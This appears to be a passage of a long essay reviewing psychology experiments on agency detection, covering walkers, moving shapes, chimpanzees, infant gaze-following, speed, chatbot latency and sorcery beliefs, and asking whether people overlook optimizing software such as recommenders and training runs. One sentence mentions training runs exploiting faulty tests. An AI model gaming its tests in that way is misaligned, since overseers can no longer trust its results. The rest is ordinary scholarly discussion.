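Nothing in Andersen's model is specific to bodies, so it also applies to abstract optimizers, although he doesn't discuss them. It predicts that people will miss an optimizer if they don't expect one and the evidence is weak. Suppose a list of videos is three times as likely to appear if a program is optimizing for watch time than if not. A viewer who thinks that 1 list in 100 comes from such a program starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with 3 to 99, or about 3%, so she sees just a list of videos. An engineer who thinks that 9 lists in 10 come from such a program starts at 9 to 1 and ends at 27 to 1, or about 96%.

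On this account, people miss optimizers for the same reason they miss faint walkers. A detector tuned to bodies would make people readier to report a walker than an optimizer, even if the two were equally common and equally hard to detect, whereas Andersen's model predicts no difference. The model also predicts that warning people about optimizers will cause false alarms, since people who learn to expect optimizers everywhere will start to see them in lists that a program shuffled at random.

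People miss many kinds of rare things. *Self generated expectations of hazard prevalence affect virtual search and rescue* (Tai, 2026) describes research on people who look for weapons in luggage X-rays or tumours in breast scans. They are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. This effect was weaker in experiments that showed experts more targets than they would meet at work. An engineer who has seen several training runs exploit faulty tests has had similar practice. Most viewers don't get this practice, because nobody tells them afterwards whether a program was steering them. Andersen uses this lack of correction to explain why ghost sightings turn into lasting beliefs, and it could also preserve a belief that nothing is there.

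Missing an optimizer for this reason isn't always under-detection. If only 1 list in 100 came from an optimizer, the viewer would be right to dismiss a list that is only three times as typical of one. She under-detects only if her expectation is lower than her past evidence supports. The people who were told 25% missed walkers because a researcher had given them a false number. Their misses show what a low expectation does, but not whether anyone's own expectations about software are too low.

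### When a miss costs nothing

A defender of error management theory can object that participants in these experiments faced no consequences for their errors. Missing a walker made of dots is no worse than imagining one. If both errors are equally bad and half of the displays contain a walker, the best c under the decision rule is zero. Maij and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiments and suggest that future researchers make the two errors differ more in their consequences.

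They also report a reply from McKay, who argues that unequal consequences of the two errors are enough to explain biased behaviour, so an experiment can reveal a bias that people bring with them only when both errors have equally bad consequences. By that standard, the lean toward "no" is evidence against a constant readiness to report agents, but much weaker evidence against a readiness that switches on in real danger.

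Frightening people with pictures does little to settle this, because a picture of a gun doesn't make it dangerous to overlook a walker on a screen. Putting hostile beings in the foggy forest was a better attempt, and the difference was at least in the predicted direction. But the participants presumably knew that nothing in the forest could hurt them. Mistakes did cost money in the Zurich experiment by Efferson and his co-authors, and people responded to the costs but not to the mention of a punisher.

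It is also hard to tell whether people are responding to how bad a miss would be or to how likely a being is to appear, because both change the best threshold in the same way. If half of the displays contain a walker and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 1/3. It is also 1/3 if the errors are equally bad and 75% of the displays contain a walker. So a person who presses the button more often after a warning about hostile beings may think that missing one would be worse or that she is more likely to meet one. Szymanek and colleagues led both groups to expect the same number of beings, but people may still have assumed that hostile ones would come after them and harmless ones would hide.

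Andersen's tumbleweed suggests a way around McKay's problem. One group could look for animals in a virtual desert and another for tumbleweed, with the two equally common and equally hard to see. Everyone would lose three euros for a miss and one euro for a false alarm. These penalties should lower c by the same amount in both groups, so they could not explain a greater readiness to report animals. A third group, with the same penalties, could look for optimized lists of videos among shuffled ones. If c was lower for animals than for tumbleweed, and the same for optimized lists as for tumbleweed, people would have a bias toward agents that does not extend to optimizers.

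## Experiments on bodies, motion and responsiveness as cues

Experiments in which people search a cloud of dots for a walker can't show whether people need a body before they attribute agency, because participants already know that any agent there would have legs. To find out, psychologists have tested objects that have a face but don't respond to the observer, objects that move but have no face, and objects that respond only when someone makes a sound.

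### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's side opens and closes like a door. The large triangle repeatedly bumps into the small one, follows the disc around inside the rectangle, and breaks the rectangle's walls after the other two have left the screen.

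Heider and Simmel asked 34 women to write down what happened in a film of moving geometric shapes. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. In one typical account, a man arranges to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The exception used geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" in her last sentence. Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or bad-tempered.

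The shapes had no faces or limbs, so people don't need a humanlike or animal body to see agents. But the shapes moved, and Heider and Simmel thought this was crucial. Viewers always said that a shape pushed or pulled the door and never that the door pushed a shape, because the door never moved unless a shape was touching it. They argued that viewers would have said the door pushed the triangle if the door had moved by itself elsewhere in the film and the triangle had not.

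The film doesn't measure how often people see agents that aren't there. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time between exposures, so viewers who saw a fight were recognizing a plot that two people had put there. Viewers could also write that a triangle was angry without believing it. The effect doesn't depend on this story, though. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of later research, describes films of only 13 to 23 seconds in which simple shapes convey many other kinds of social scene.

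### Monkeys, a cube and a pyramid

In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) varied shape and motion separately to compare their effects. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo used a touchscreen to walk through a virtual arena and catch a pig or a boar, and each catch earned them fruit. In the test trials, a rival either reached the prey first or stood beside it while it fell over and disappeared, so the chimpanzees couldn't win.

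The four rivals were a capuchin monkey, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved and the other two stayed still. Each chimpanzee had 240 test trials over 20 sessions, mixed with an equal number of trials that it could win. The researchers recorded whether it reacted emotionally to the rival, for example by vocalising, spitting or banging on the screen within 3 centimetres of the rival's image. The chimpanzees banged on the screen in 84% of the trials with a reaction.

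The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004). The effect of self-started motion fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). In separate analyses of each animal, the difference between monkeys and shapes was significant in five of the six, and the effect of motion was significant in two.

Frustration at losing fruit doesn't explain the difference on its own, since the chimpanzees lost to all four rivals. They also reacted to the monkeys 24 times in trials they could win, compared with twice for the shapes. Sometimes a chimpanzee went over and banged on a monkey before collecting its prey.

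The experiment didn't completely separate shape from motion. The moving monkeys walked on their limbs while the moving shapes glided, so the monkeys had an extra animate cue. Even the stationary monkeys bobbed their heads slightly. Trials also lasted 30 seconds when the rival moved and 20 when it stood still, so the chimpanzees had about 25 seconds rather than 15 to react after the prey fell. That extra time may explain some of the apparent effect of motion.

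All six animals had also lost food to a virtual elephant and a virtual gorilla in an earlier experiment, so they may already have learned that animals on this screen take food, even though the four new rivals were unfamiliar, as Rapport Munro and colleagues emphasise. Deciding what counted as a reaction was also partly subjective. A second person, who didn't know the study's questions, coded a fifth of the videos and agreed substantially with the main coder (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Finally, a chimpanzee might have recognised the pyramid as an agent but seen no point in threatening it.

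Rapport Munro and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees saw only the monkeys as agents. None of the four rivals was an agent, because the moving ones followed fixed straight paths and the others did nothing. Threatening a stationary monkey was therefore a false alarm, apparently caused by how the monkey looked. Ignoring the pyramid was not a miss, since the pyramid took the same path every time and nobody tested whether it would recover from a disturbance. The study is evidence that an animal's shape encourages over-detection, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees overlook optimizers that lack an animal's shape.

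### Why moving by itself is not enough

People don't see everything that moves by itself as an agent. In the research that Rapport Munro and colleagues review, children and adults do not see an agent in a new object that moves at random, but they do if it chooses between targets, goes around an obstacle or responds to something else. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* similarly concludes that simple self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to see an agent.

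Babies do notice self-started motion, though. In one experiment described there, five-month-olds saw a box start moving by itself and were not surprised when it later reversed direction or stayed still when hit. They were surprised when a box that had moved only when a hand pushed it did the same. They seem to have concluded that the first box could power its own movement, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it wanted to go somewhere. According to *There's something inside*, infants are surprised to find that a self-propelled box is hollow only if they have also seen a person interact with it socially.

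The path matters more. The babies who took a plain block for an agent had seen it reach its target by two routes. Fields notes that infants don't see an agent in a self-propelled object that follows an unchanging and usually straight path. The pyramid that glided past the chimpanzees followed such a path. He also argues that the brain's fast pathway for tracking movement can identify an agent without help from the pathway that processes features such as faces. The chimpanzees' stronger reaction to shape doesn't contradict this, because the researchers never showed them a shape that varied its path.

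A face can lead babies to expect something to move efficiently even when its path gives no sign that it is an agent. Fields describes an experiment in which babies of six and a half months watched a person, a robot with a humanlike face and a plain block approach a target. The babies were surprised when the person or the robot took a pointless detour, but not when the block did, apparently because the block had not varied its route in this experiment.

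People may not see an object as an agent, even when it moves toward a goal, if something else could be moving it. In another experiment that Rapport Munro and colleagues describe, infants treated a featureless object as an agent when it moved toward a goal, but not when it had a rod attached that extended out of view, presumably because someone could have been moving it from the other end. A viewer who attributes a recommender's goal to the company that runs it may be reasoning the same way.

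### A furry object that answers

An object can also give evidence of agency by responding. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested this with 83 one-year-olds. Their object was about the size of a dog, had brown artificial fur, and could beep, flash a light and turn. It had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others.

The experiment went as follows:

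1. The infant faced the object for a minute. In the responsive groups, it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved.
2. In the unresponsive groups, it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule copied from another infant's session.
3. The object then beeped and turned 45 degrees to the left or right.
4. The researchers counted how often the infant looked in the direction it had turned and subtracted the looks in the other direction.

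A fifth group faced a real person, who answered with winks and remarks such as "um hum". A score of zero means the infants didn't follow the turn at all.

| What the infant faced | Has a face | Responds to the infant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Yes | 1.62 |
| Furry object | Yes | Yes | 1.54 |
| Furry object | No | Yes | 1.35 |
| Furry object | Yes | No | 1.18 |
| Furry object | No | No | −0.46 |

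Either a face or responsiveness was enough for the infants to follow the object, and having both made little difference. The object in the last row still had fur, made noises and turned by itself, but the infants didn't follow it (its score was not significantly different from zero).

Susan Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether a baby who follows an object's turn attributes a mind to it. But adults who watched the same object with an experimenter showed a matching pattern. In the three conditions in which the infants had followed the object's turn, the adults explained the turning in terms of what it wanted or was looking at. In the fourth, most described a brown thing that made noise and turned.

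Infants also use responsiveness as a cue when a figure is on a screen. *Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) describes experiments in which eight-month-olds followed the attention of a computer-generated figure that had moved in response to their gaze, and twelve-month-olds did the same after one had moved in response to their kicks. A later experiment removed the movement.

Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, used cartoons of two drop-shaped figures that stayed still and took turns producing sounds. Each turn consisted of three sounds, and the figure that made them glowed. The three groups of 48 infants differed in how the second figure answered the first:

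| Sounds from the first figure | Answer | Did infants later follow the figure's turn? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | A–B–C, an exact copy | No |
| A–B–C | A–B–E or A–D–E, a partial copy | Yes |
| A–B–C | D–E–F, unrelated | No |

Tauzin and Gergely reason that two agents pursuing something together have to adjust to each other, and that neither exact copying nor random behaviour achieves this. Only the partial copies showed this kind of adjustment. The first two groups came from an earlier experiment and the researchers added the third later, so this wasn't a single randomised comparison. None of the infants saw a face, limbs or motion during the exchange, yet those in the partial-copy group apparently still perceived an agent.

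A recommender could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a viewer watches a video about sourdough, and the next list keeps half the old videos and replaces the rest with videos about baking. The change depends partly on what she watched, but she couldn't have predicted it exactly. A fixed list would be like the exact copy, and a randomly shuffled one like the unrelated sounds. If adults are sensitive to this pattern, as infants seem to be, a viewer could get a cue to agency from a program with no body.

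### Answering the observer or answering someone else

Most abstract optimizers don't respond directly to the person who might notice them, and watching one thing respond to another is weaker evidence of agency. Beier and Carey showed one-year-olds a similar furry object, without a face, that always made the same pattern of beeps and flashes. In some groups, it seemed to answer an experimenter who talked to it or clapped his hands while smiling at it, and the infants then followed its turns. They didn't follow its turns when he clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression, even if he stared at the object throughout. The object's responses had the same timing in all these conditions.

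Beier and Carey then tested 89 adults with a green object that had no fur or head. They asked two written questions about what had happened and counted how many adults used psychological terms such as "looking" or "wanting".

| What the adults watched | Used psychological terms |
|---|---|
| The object answered a person who talked to it | 11 of 19 |
| A person talked to it, but it stayed silent | 6 of 20 |
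| It beeped beside a silent person | 3 of 16 |
| It answered a person clapping sticks | 2 of 17 |
| It answered the flashing lights of another object | 2 of 17 |

These adults knew they were looking at a machine, so their words may reflect how natural a description felt more than what they believed. But the last row is closely relevant to software, since programs often exchange signals with other programs. An engineer watching a log of the exchanges in a training run would see no social setting.

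The result also seems to conflict with the result of the cartoon experiment, in which neither figure was a person. This may be because each cartoon figure partly repeated the other's sounds, whereas the green object answered at the right time without copying anything. The two experiments also differed greatly in their methods and in the ages of the people they tested, so this explanation needs its own test.

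### The same program behind a face and a laptop

Adults have expectations about machines that infants lack. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, Terada and Yamada (2017) asked 25 students in Japan to imagine playing a competitive game against a person, a bear-like robot, a humanoid robot or a laptop. The students watched a video of each opponent and rated its qualities. The laptop had no face and only produced lines of text, but it scored significantly higher than the bear-like robot on a group of qualities that included logical thinking, making decisions and being goal-directed. The students rated the person as more unpredictable than any of the machines, and neither robot differed significantly from the laptop on this measure.

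In a second experiment, 85 students played against one of these four opponents, but a simple program always chose the opponent's moves. Each player secretly chose heads or tails, and the winner depended on whether the choices matched. In most of the games, the opponent followed an obvious pattern for five rounds and then broke it in the sixth, which was worth 20 times as much. Students facing a machine tried to exploit its pattern, while those who thought they were facing a person played less predictably, as if expecting further tricks.

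The students who treated their opponent as a machine with fixed rules were right. The program broke its pattern in the same way every time, so the best response was to learn this and exploit it. Terada and Yamada show that appearance changes how people respond to identical behaviour, but the students who made mistakes did so because they overestimated the program. To find under-detection, a researcher would need a case where a machine adapts to its opponent and people keep playing as though it didn't.

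### Which cues an abstract optimizer can give

The table compares two abstract optimizers by the cues in these experiments.

| Cue | Enough without the others? | Recommender | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or animal shape | Yes for infants, and probably for chimpanzees | Absent | Absent |
| Self-started motion | No | Absent | Absent |
| Response to the observer | Yes for infants | Visible on the screen | Visible only if the observer intervenes |
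| Partly predictable exchange | Yes for infants | Visible on the screen | Absent in ordinary use |
| Varied routes to one target | Yes for infants who can see the path | Visible in records of many sessions | Visible in records of several runs or disturbances |

The missing cues matter less than they might seem, because self-started motion isn't enough by itself to suggest an agent and the other cues can replace a face. A recommender can respond to a viewer and exchange signals with her, though less obviously than a chatbot does. Its responses may come too slowly, however. Johnson and colleagues counted a response only if it came less than a second after the infant's action, and a list that changes overnight is much slower.

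Varied routes to one target are harder to notice. When a viewer loses interest in cooking videos, a program that optimizes for watch time might recommend football and then true crime until her sessions are long again. Each step looks like an ordinary change of topic, and only someone who compares the sessions can see the common target. Likewise, a training run may recover from two disturbances through quite different settings, which an engineer can see only if she keeps the records. By contrast, the babies saw the block take both routes within minutes and in one place.

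People might learn to recognise such a pattern, but learning to explain things by mechanisms could also make them less likely to recognise it. An engineer, for example, might see only arithmetic in a training run. Children start learning about mechanisms early. Fields reviews studies in which three-year-olds understand that some toys need batteries, four-year-olds understand that a wire can make something work, and children of four to five understand that a remote control can act at a distance.

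These experiments count against the view that people detect agency only in things with bodies, since an object can seem like an agent because of how it moves or responds. They leave *silent optimizers*, which neither move nor respond to the person watching, largely untested. The usual method with infants can't test them, because it measures whether a baby looks where an object turns, and a training run can't turn to face anything. The motionless figures in the cartoons were still visible objects that glowed when they made a sound. An engineer watching a score rise from 0.612 to 0.613 sees no such object, so how babies respond to a furry object that beeps is poor evidence of what she will notice.

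## Experiments on speed: why very fast and very slow processes seem mindless

People might also overlook a training run because of its pace. A houseplant bends toward a window too slowly for anyone to see it move, but in a time-lapse film it can look as if it wants the light. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) uses a similar example to introduce timescale bias, the tendency to attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. During a training run, a computer may do billions of calculations a second for weeks. If the bias extends to software, the run could seem mindless because its individual steps are too fast and its overall progress is too slow.

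### Sloths, robots and pedestrians

Morewedge and his co-authors first asked 240 students and passers-by about the speeds and minds of 22 things, including humans, dogs, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks. Each person rated 10 or 11 of them by marking two lines, one running from not moving at all to moving faster than the eye can see, and the other from not appearing to have a mind to definitely appearing to have one. The further a thing's speed was from human speed, the less mind people gave it. The average within-person correlation was between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups they surveyed.

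Rocks and vines barely move and have no brain, so they would push the correlation in this direction even if speed had no effect on the ratings. But the pattern also appeared among animals alone. A curve that peaked at medium speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in the animals' mind ratings, while a straight line accounted for only 6%. Brain weight did not predict the ratings. Still, a sloth differs from a wolf in many ways besides speed, so this study can't show that speed itself matters.

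In the second study, 63 students watched nine short films of robots, plastic figures such as Godzilla, and a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle. Every film had three versions. The medium version matched the rhythm of human walking, the slow one ran at 7% to 45% of that speed, and the fast one ran 2.5 to 8 times faster. Each student saw three films at each speed and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the thing in each film seemed. The ratings were highest at medium speed and lowest at high speed. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the fastest machines may have looked automated, and therefore incapable of thought.

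But the fast films lasted only 3 seconds on average, compared with 88 for the slow ones, so students had much less time to form an impression.

In the third study, 49 students rated real pedestrians. On average, they rated people walking at a normal pace of about 1.4 metres a second as more intelligent, more competent and more clearly having a mind than people walking much faster or slower. This time the slowest walkers got the lowest ratings. Morewedge and his co-authors suspect that the two studies differ on which extreme seems more mindless only because they tested different ranges of speed.

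### A blob that never changes speed

These results don't show whether people respond to a particular range of speeds or to speed relative to nearby humans. To find out, Morewedge and his co-authors showed 94 students a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozes down a city street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved at the same speed for everyone. In the background, cartoon people walked a dog, jogged and smoked at the blob's pace, a third of that pace, or about three times that pace.

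Students rated the blob's mind highest when the people moved at the blob's pace. If absolute speed mattered instead, all three groups should have rated it about equally. The design also rules out the explanation that fast things are harder to follow and slow things are boring, because every student saw the blob do the same things for the same length of time.

However, the effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.04), and its p-value was 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. This is the only one of the four experiments that separates relative speed from absolute speed, and its statistical evidence is the weakest.

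### What mind-reading is good for

Morewedge and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is that guessing what an animal wants is useful only if the guess can change the outcome. People can't outmanoeuvre a much faster animal, so they do better with a fixed rule such as playing dead. They can walk away from a sloth without knowing what it wants. When an animal is about as fast as they are, knowing where it means to go could decide whether they escape. The other explanation is that people learn by imitation, which works best when they understand what someone is trying to do and could do it themselves at that speed.

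The blob is awkward for both explanations, because a viewer could have outrun or copied it equally well in all three cartoons. Morewedge and his co-authors think people probably take their idea of normal speed from their surroundings. If so, the bias is a rough habit, and people don't work out each time whether they could escape.

The explanation about escape also concerns how people attribute minds rather than how they detect agents. A woman must notice a bear before she can play dead, but she might notice it instantly and give no thought to its intentions. A low mind rating for a fast animal therefore doesn't mean that people failed to detect it.

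### Smart or scheming

Participants in the third study rated the pedestrians on desirable qualities. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, suspected that people simply think better of someone who walks at a normal speed. They showed the same films to 96 students and added undesirable qualities that also require a mind. If people walking at a normal speed seem to have more mind, they should seem both smarter and more scheming.

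| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight positive qualities | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Eight negative qualities | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| "Smart" | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| "Scheming" | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

People walking at average speed seemed nicer, but they did not seem to have more of every mental quality. How much the students liked a walker accounted for about 22% of the link between unusual speed and the positive ratings, and 63% of its link with the negative ones. In a pilot study with 51 other students, ratings of how conscious the walkers were hardly changed with speed (5.16, 5.24 and 5.22).

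If the same were true of software, a very fast program might seem sinister rather than mindless. But Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers, and acknowledge that their explanation may not apply to anything else. People know that a pedestrian has a mind but are unsure whether a robot does.

It is also unclear how far from normal a speed must be to affect how much mind people attribute. In a student thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) points out that the slow and fast pedestrians in the original films moved at speeds people almost never walk at. Zhuzha filmed walkers at 3.9, 4.7 and 5.7 kilometres an hour, all within the normal range, and analysed ratings from 64 students. The average mind ratings were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7, so the effect did not appear. However, with only about 21 students at each speed, the study could have missed a small effect. Its films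 also showed an empty street, so the students had no other pedestrians for comparison.

Zhuzha also secretly timed the students' own walking by sending them down a corridor to deliver a questionnaire. Students whose pace matched the walker's did not attribute more mind to the walker than other students did. This counts against the idea that people see minds in whatever moves as they do.

### Faster films and slower ones

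A later experiment tested whether animated figures seem mindless when they move very fast. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) asked students to describe films of two stick figures and scored the descriptions from 0 (no purpose) to 5 (one figure tries to manipulate the other's mind). One group saw the films at about 10 frames a second and the other at about 26, a rate that made the figures look unnaturally fast.

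| What the figures did | Slower film | Faster film |
|---|---|---|
| Moved at random | 1.48 | 0.54 |
| Did something together, such as chasing or dancing | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Seemed to react to each other's thoughts, as in a trick | 3.52 | 3.25 |

The faster films scored lower, although the difference in the last row fell just short of significance. The biggest drop was for random movement, where there was no purpose to see. The gap between chasing or dancing and random movement widened from 0.92 to 1.60, so the students who saw the faster films distinguished purposeful from random movement more sharply. If speed affects judgments of software in the same way, it might prevent more false alarms than it causes misses. This evidence is only suggestive, because Morales-Bader and colleagues took the slower group from an earlier experiment instead of assigning students to the two speeds at random.

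Evidence about slow movement seems to count against timescale bias. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers could judge the same act to be more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018) attributes this to the impression that the offender had longer to think. However, *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (2020) found that playback speed made no significant difference to elite football officials' judgments of intent.

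These results needn't contradict timescale bias, because people watching a replay already know that the footballer has a mind and wonder whether he had time to make a decision, while people watching a slow robot wonder whether it has a mind at all. A training run is more like the robot, but an engineer who already thinks of it as pursuing a score might see its slowness as patience.

### Answers that come too quickly

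Chatbots let researchers study the effects of speed in something that has no limbs and does not move through space. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the system was thinking or processing.

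The way an answer appears matters too. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes wrote out a fresh answer gradually and sometimes displayed a stored one all at once. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant versions superficial. Among answers that appeared gradually, a longer wait brought no detectable benefit.

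Both studies measured the quality of answers, not how much mind people saw in the chatbots. Chen and colleagues describe a customer-service experiment that comes closer to measuring that. After a chatbot had failed to understand them, customers got unusually quick replies from a human with AI assistance, and they took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot. They apparently associated great speed with automation, much as Morewedge and his co-authors suggested for the fastest robots.

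There is less evidence that very slow processes seem mindless. Answers that took 20 seconds did not seem less thoughtful than answers that took 9. However, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made animated characters seem less competent. These delays are all far shorter than a training run.

### From a blob to a training run

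The argument that timescale bias hides training runs goes as follows:

1. People see less mind in things that move much faster or much slower than humans.
2. A single update to a model's settings is much faster than a human action, and the whole run is much slower.
3. People should therefore see little mind in a training run at either scale.

The claim about updates is true of only some training runs. A small program like the one that moves w toward 3 can make a huge number of updates in a second, but a single update to a very large model can take several seconds, about as long as pouring a cup of tea. The individual multiplications within that update are extremely fast, but none of them pushes the model toward a target by itself.

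The whole run is so slow that the experiments offer little guidance. The slowest film of a robot or toy ran at about a fourteenth of normal speed, whereas a 30-day run lasts about 260,000 times as long as a ten-second action. The experiments that measured mind attribution also all used processes with visible motion, while an engineer sees the updates only through a chart. The chart might refresh every few seconds, or she might check it once a day, so the pace she perceives depends partly on the software that draws it.

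People may find a training run mindless and still know that it pushes toward a higher score. Morewedge and his co-authors asked about intention, which is close to the pursuit of a goal, but they averaged the answers with those about consciousness, thought and intelligence.

Speed is also poor evidence of whether software optimizes for anything. A program that ranks videos to increase watch time and one that shuffles them may both finish in a fraction of a second. Viewers who dismissed both because they were fast would have a higher c, but they would be no worse at telling the two programs apart.

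Time-lapse recordings could test whether pace matters. A researcher could scramble a model's settings, record its score as it falls and recovers, and compress the recording to 30 seconds for one group and one second for another. Both groups would also see charts of numbers that drift at random, and would predict where each line goes after a disturbance. If pace keeps people from noticing optimizers, the 30-second group should be better at predicting which lines recover.

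In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch describes trying something similar in reverse. He told about 30 people that humans are to AI as plants are to humans, and showed about half of them a film slowed down until the people in it barely moved. Those who saw the film seemed to spend longer thinking of ways that AI could go wrong. This was an informal trial of how to persuade people, and it didn't test whether the film made them better at spotting an optimizer.

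## Studies of agents nobody sees: misfortune, conspiracies and companies

In ordinary life, people often infer an agent from an event alone, whereas participants in the experiments on shape, motion and speed always had something to watch or listen to. When a crop fails, a farmer may suspect a jealous neighbour, and when an assassin shoots a president, many people suspect the secret service. Nobody has seen or heard the supposed culprit at work, so these inferences are the strongest evidence against the view that the bias toward agents is limited to animate cues. But the culprit in sorcery and conspiracy theories is a hidden person, and someone who is quick to suspect hidden people may still overlook a process that works without them.

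### Swords and footprints

The narrow version of HADD covers only things that look, sound or move like an agent, while the broad version adds events and marks that an agent might have caused. Vridar's *Gods 4 an anthropology of religion perspective* (2020), a blog post that discusses Barrett's account, gives the example of a visitor to a castle who sees a sword fall. A sword cannot move itself, so if its movement seems to have a goal, the detector searches for an agent, and the visitor has a vague sense that someone unseen moved it. If she has heard that ghosts haunt the castle, she may now believe it.

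Barrett also includes physical traces among the things the detector may attribute to an agent. Vridar objects that the word "traces" begs the question. This seems right, since a mark in the grass is a trace of someone only if someone made it.

The broad version needs no animate cues, which protects the theory from much of the laboratory evidence. People searching for faint walkers tend to say that nobody is there, but that doesn't show how they would react to a falling sword. However, the broad version may combine two quite different abilities, spotting a figure in the dark and working out who moved a sword. In *What's HIDD'n in the HADD?*, Lisdorf notes that scholars of religion agree that hyperactive agency detection is a basic function of the mind but describe it in different ways, and he asks what it actually is. Willard and Russell-Wilks, who reject the detector, think inferring an unseen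 mind takes time and effort.

### Why the snake was there

In many small societies without a state, people blame deaths, illnesses and failed hunts on someone's harmful magic. In *The Agential View of Misfortune*, Planer and Sterelny (2024) compare classic studies of three peoples who did so. Among the Azande in Africa, a specialist would give a chicken a measured dose of poison and ask it whether, for example, a certain neighbour had made a goat sick. People took the chicken's death or survival as the answer. The Yolngu of northern Australia used Western technology and medicine in the 1970s but still feared sorcerers. Among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea, about a third of adult deaths were violent, and accusations of sorcery led to more than half of those.

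If a man died of snakebite, these people knew that snake venom can kill. But they also asked why the snake was there just as he walked by, and concluded that someone had sent it. This seems to contradict Willard and Russell-Wilks, who expect people to explain events by someone's intentions when they lack a mechanical explanation. They can reply that venom explains the death but not the coincidence, and their own examples of hard questions include why misfortune happens to some people and not to others.

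People in these societies don't look for a culprit every time something goes wrong. An Azande man who hurts his foot on a walk is unlikely to suspect witchcraft unless the injury is severe or becomes infected. If people ask who caused an event only when it hurts someone, they won't ask what caused a training score to rise from 0.612 to 0.613.

Planer and Sterelny dispute the assumption that false alarms do little harm compared with misses. They argue that humans have been armed hunters since at least the Middle Pleistocene, hundreds of thousands of years ago, so hidden predators threatened them less. False alarms also became more harmful, because a hunter who avoids a patch of forest may give up a large and rare meal. Suppose a false alarm now does 5 units of harm and a miss does 20. Under the decision rule, a person should raise the alarm only if the probability of a threat is above 20%,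 compared with just under 1% when the harms were 1 and 100.

The anthropologist Manvir Singh suggests that the danger came from other people instead. Planer and Sterelny doubt this, because foragers live close together in open-sided shelters and recognise one another's tracks, which makes it hard to plot in secret. Unfounded suspicion also damages friendships that people depend on. They admit that this picture of forager life is controversial, but argue that making an unnecessary enemy would be even worse in a more quarrelsome society. Nobody can now measure how much missed plots and false suspicions harmed our ancestors, which weakens the original argument as much as their reply.

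Two of their objections depend less on weighing harms. A bias toward seeing agents doesn't explain why people accuse one another when they could blame the dangerous spirits they already believe in. Fear of sorcery also wouldn't protect anyone from real plotters. A person with real enemies should watch for coldness and listen to gossip, but someone who leaves camp to hide her urine from sorcerers gives the others a chance to talk about her while she is away.

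Planer and Sterelny's own explanation starts with who benefits from belief in harmful magic. In one Gebusi case, a man who had often quarrelled with his wife died alone in the forest. A specialist in magic cleared her of suspicion and blamed outsiders, and she later provided the specialist with sexual services. Such rewards explain why specialists promote the belief, but not why everyone else accepts it. Planer and Sterelny tentatively suggest that the belief grew out of trust in shamans, who heal in public and may help their patients through the placebo effect. People who accept that magic can heal can easily suppose that someone could also use it to harm.

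This explanation does not require a hyperactive detector. It also fits Van Leeuwen and van Elk's model, in which people get their general beliefs about unseen agents mostly from their culture and use intuitions of agency to form beliefs about their own lives. Beliefs about sorcery therefore show that people can infer agents without animate cues, but they are poor evidence of an innate readiness to do so.

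### A plot behind the news

A conspiracy theory attributes an event to a group of people who secretly work together to do harm. Such theories are common. *Conspiracy Theories* (van Prooijen and van Vugt, 2018) cites a survey which found that, in 2004, 49% of New York City residents believed the US government was complicit in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

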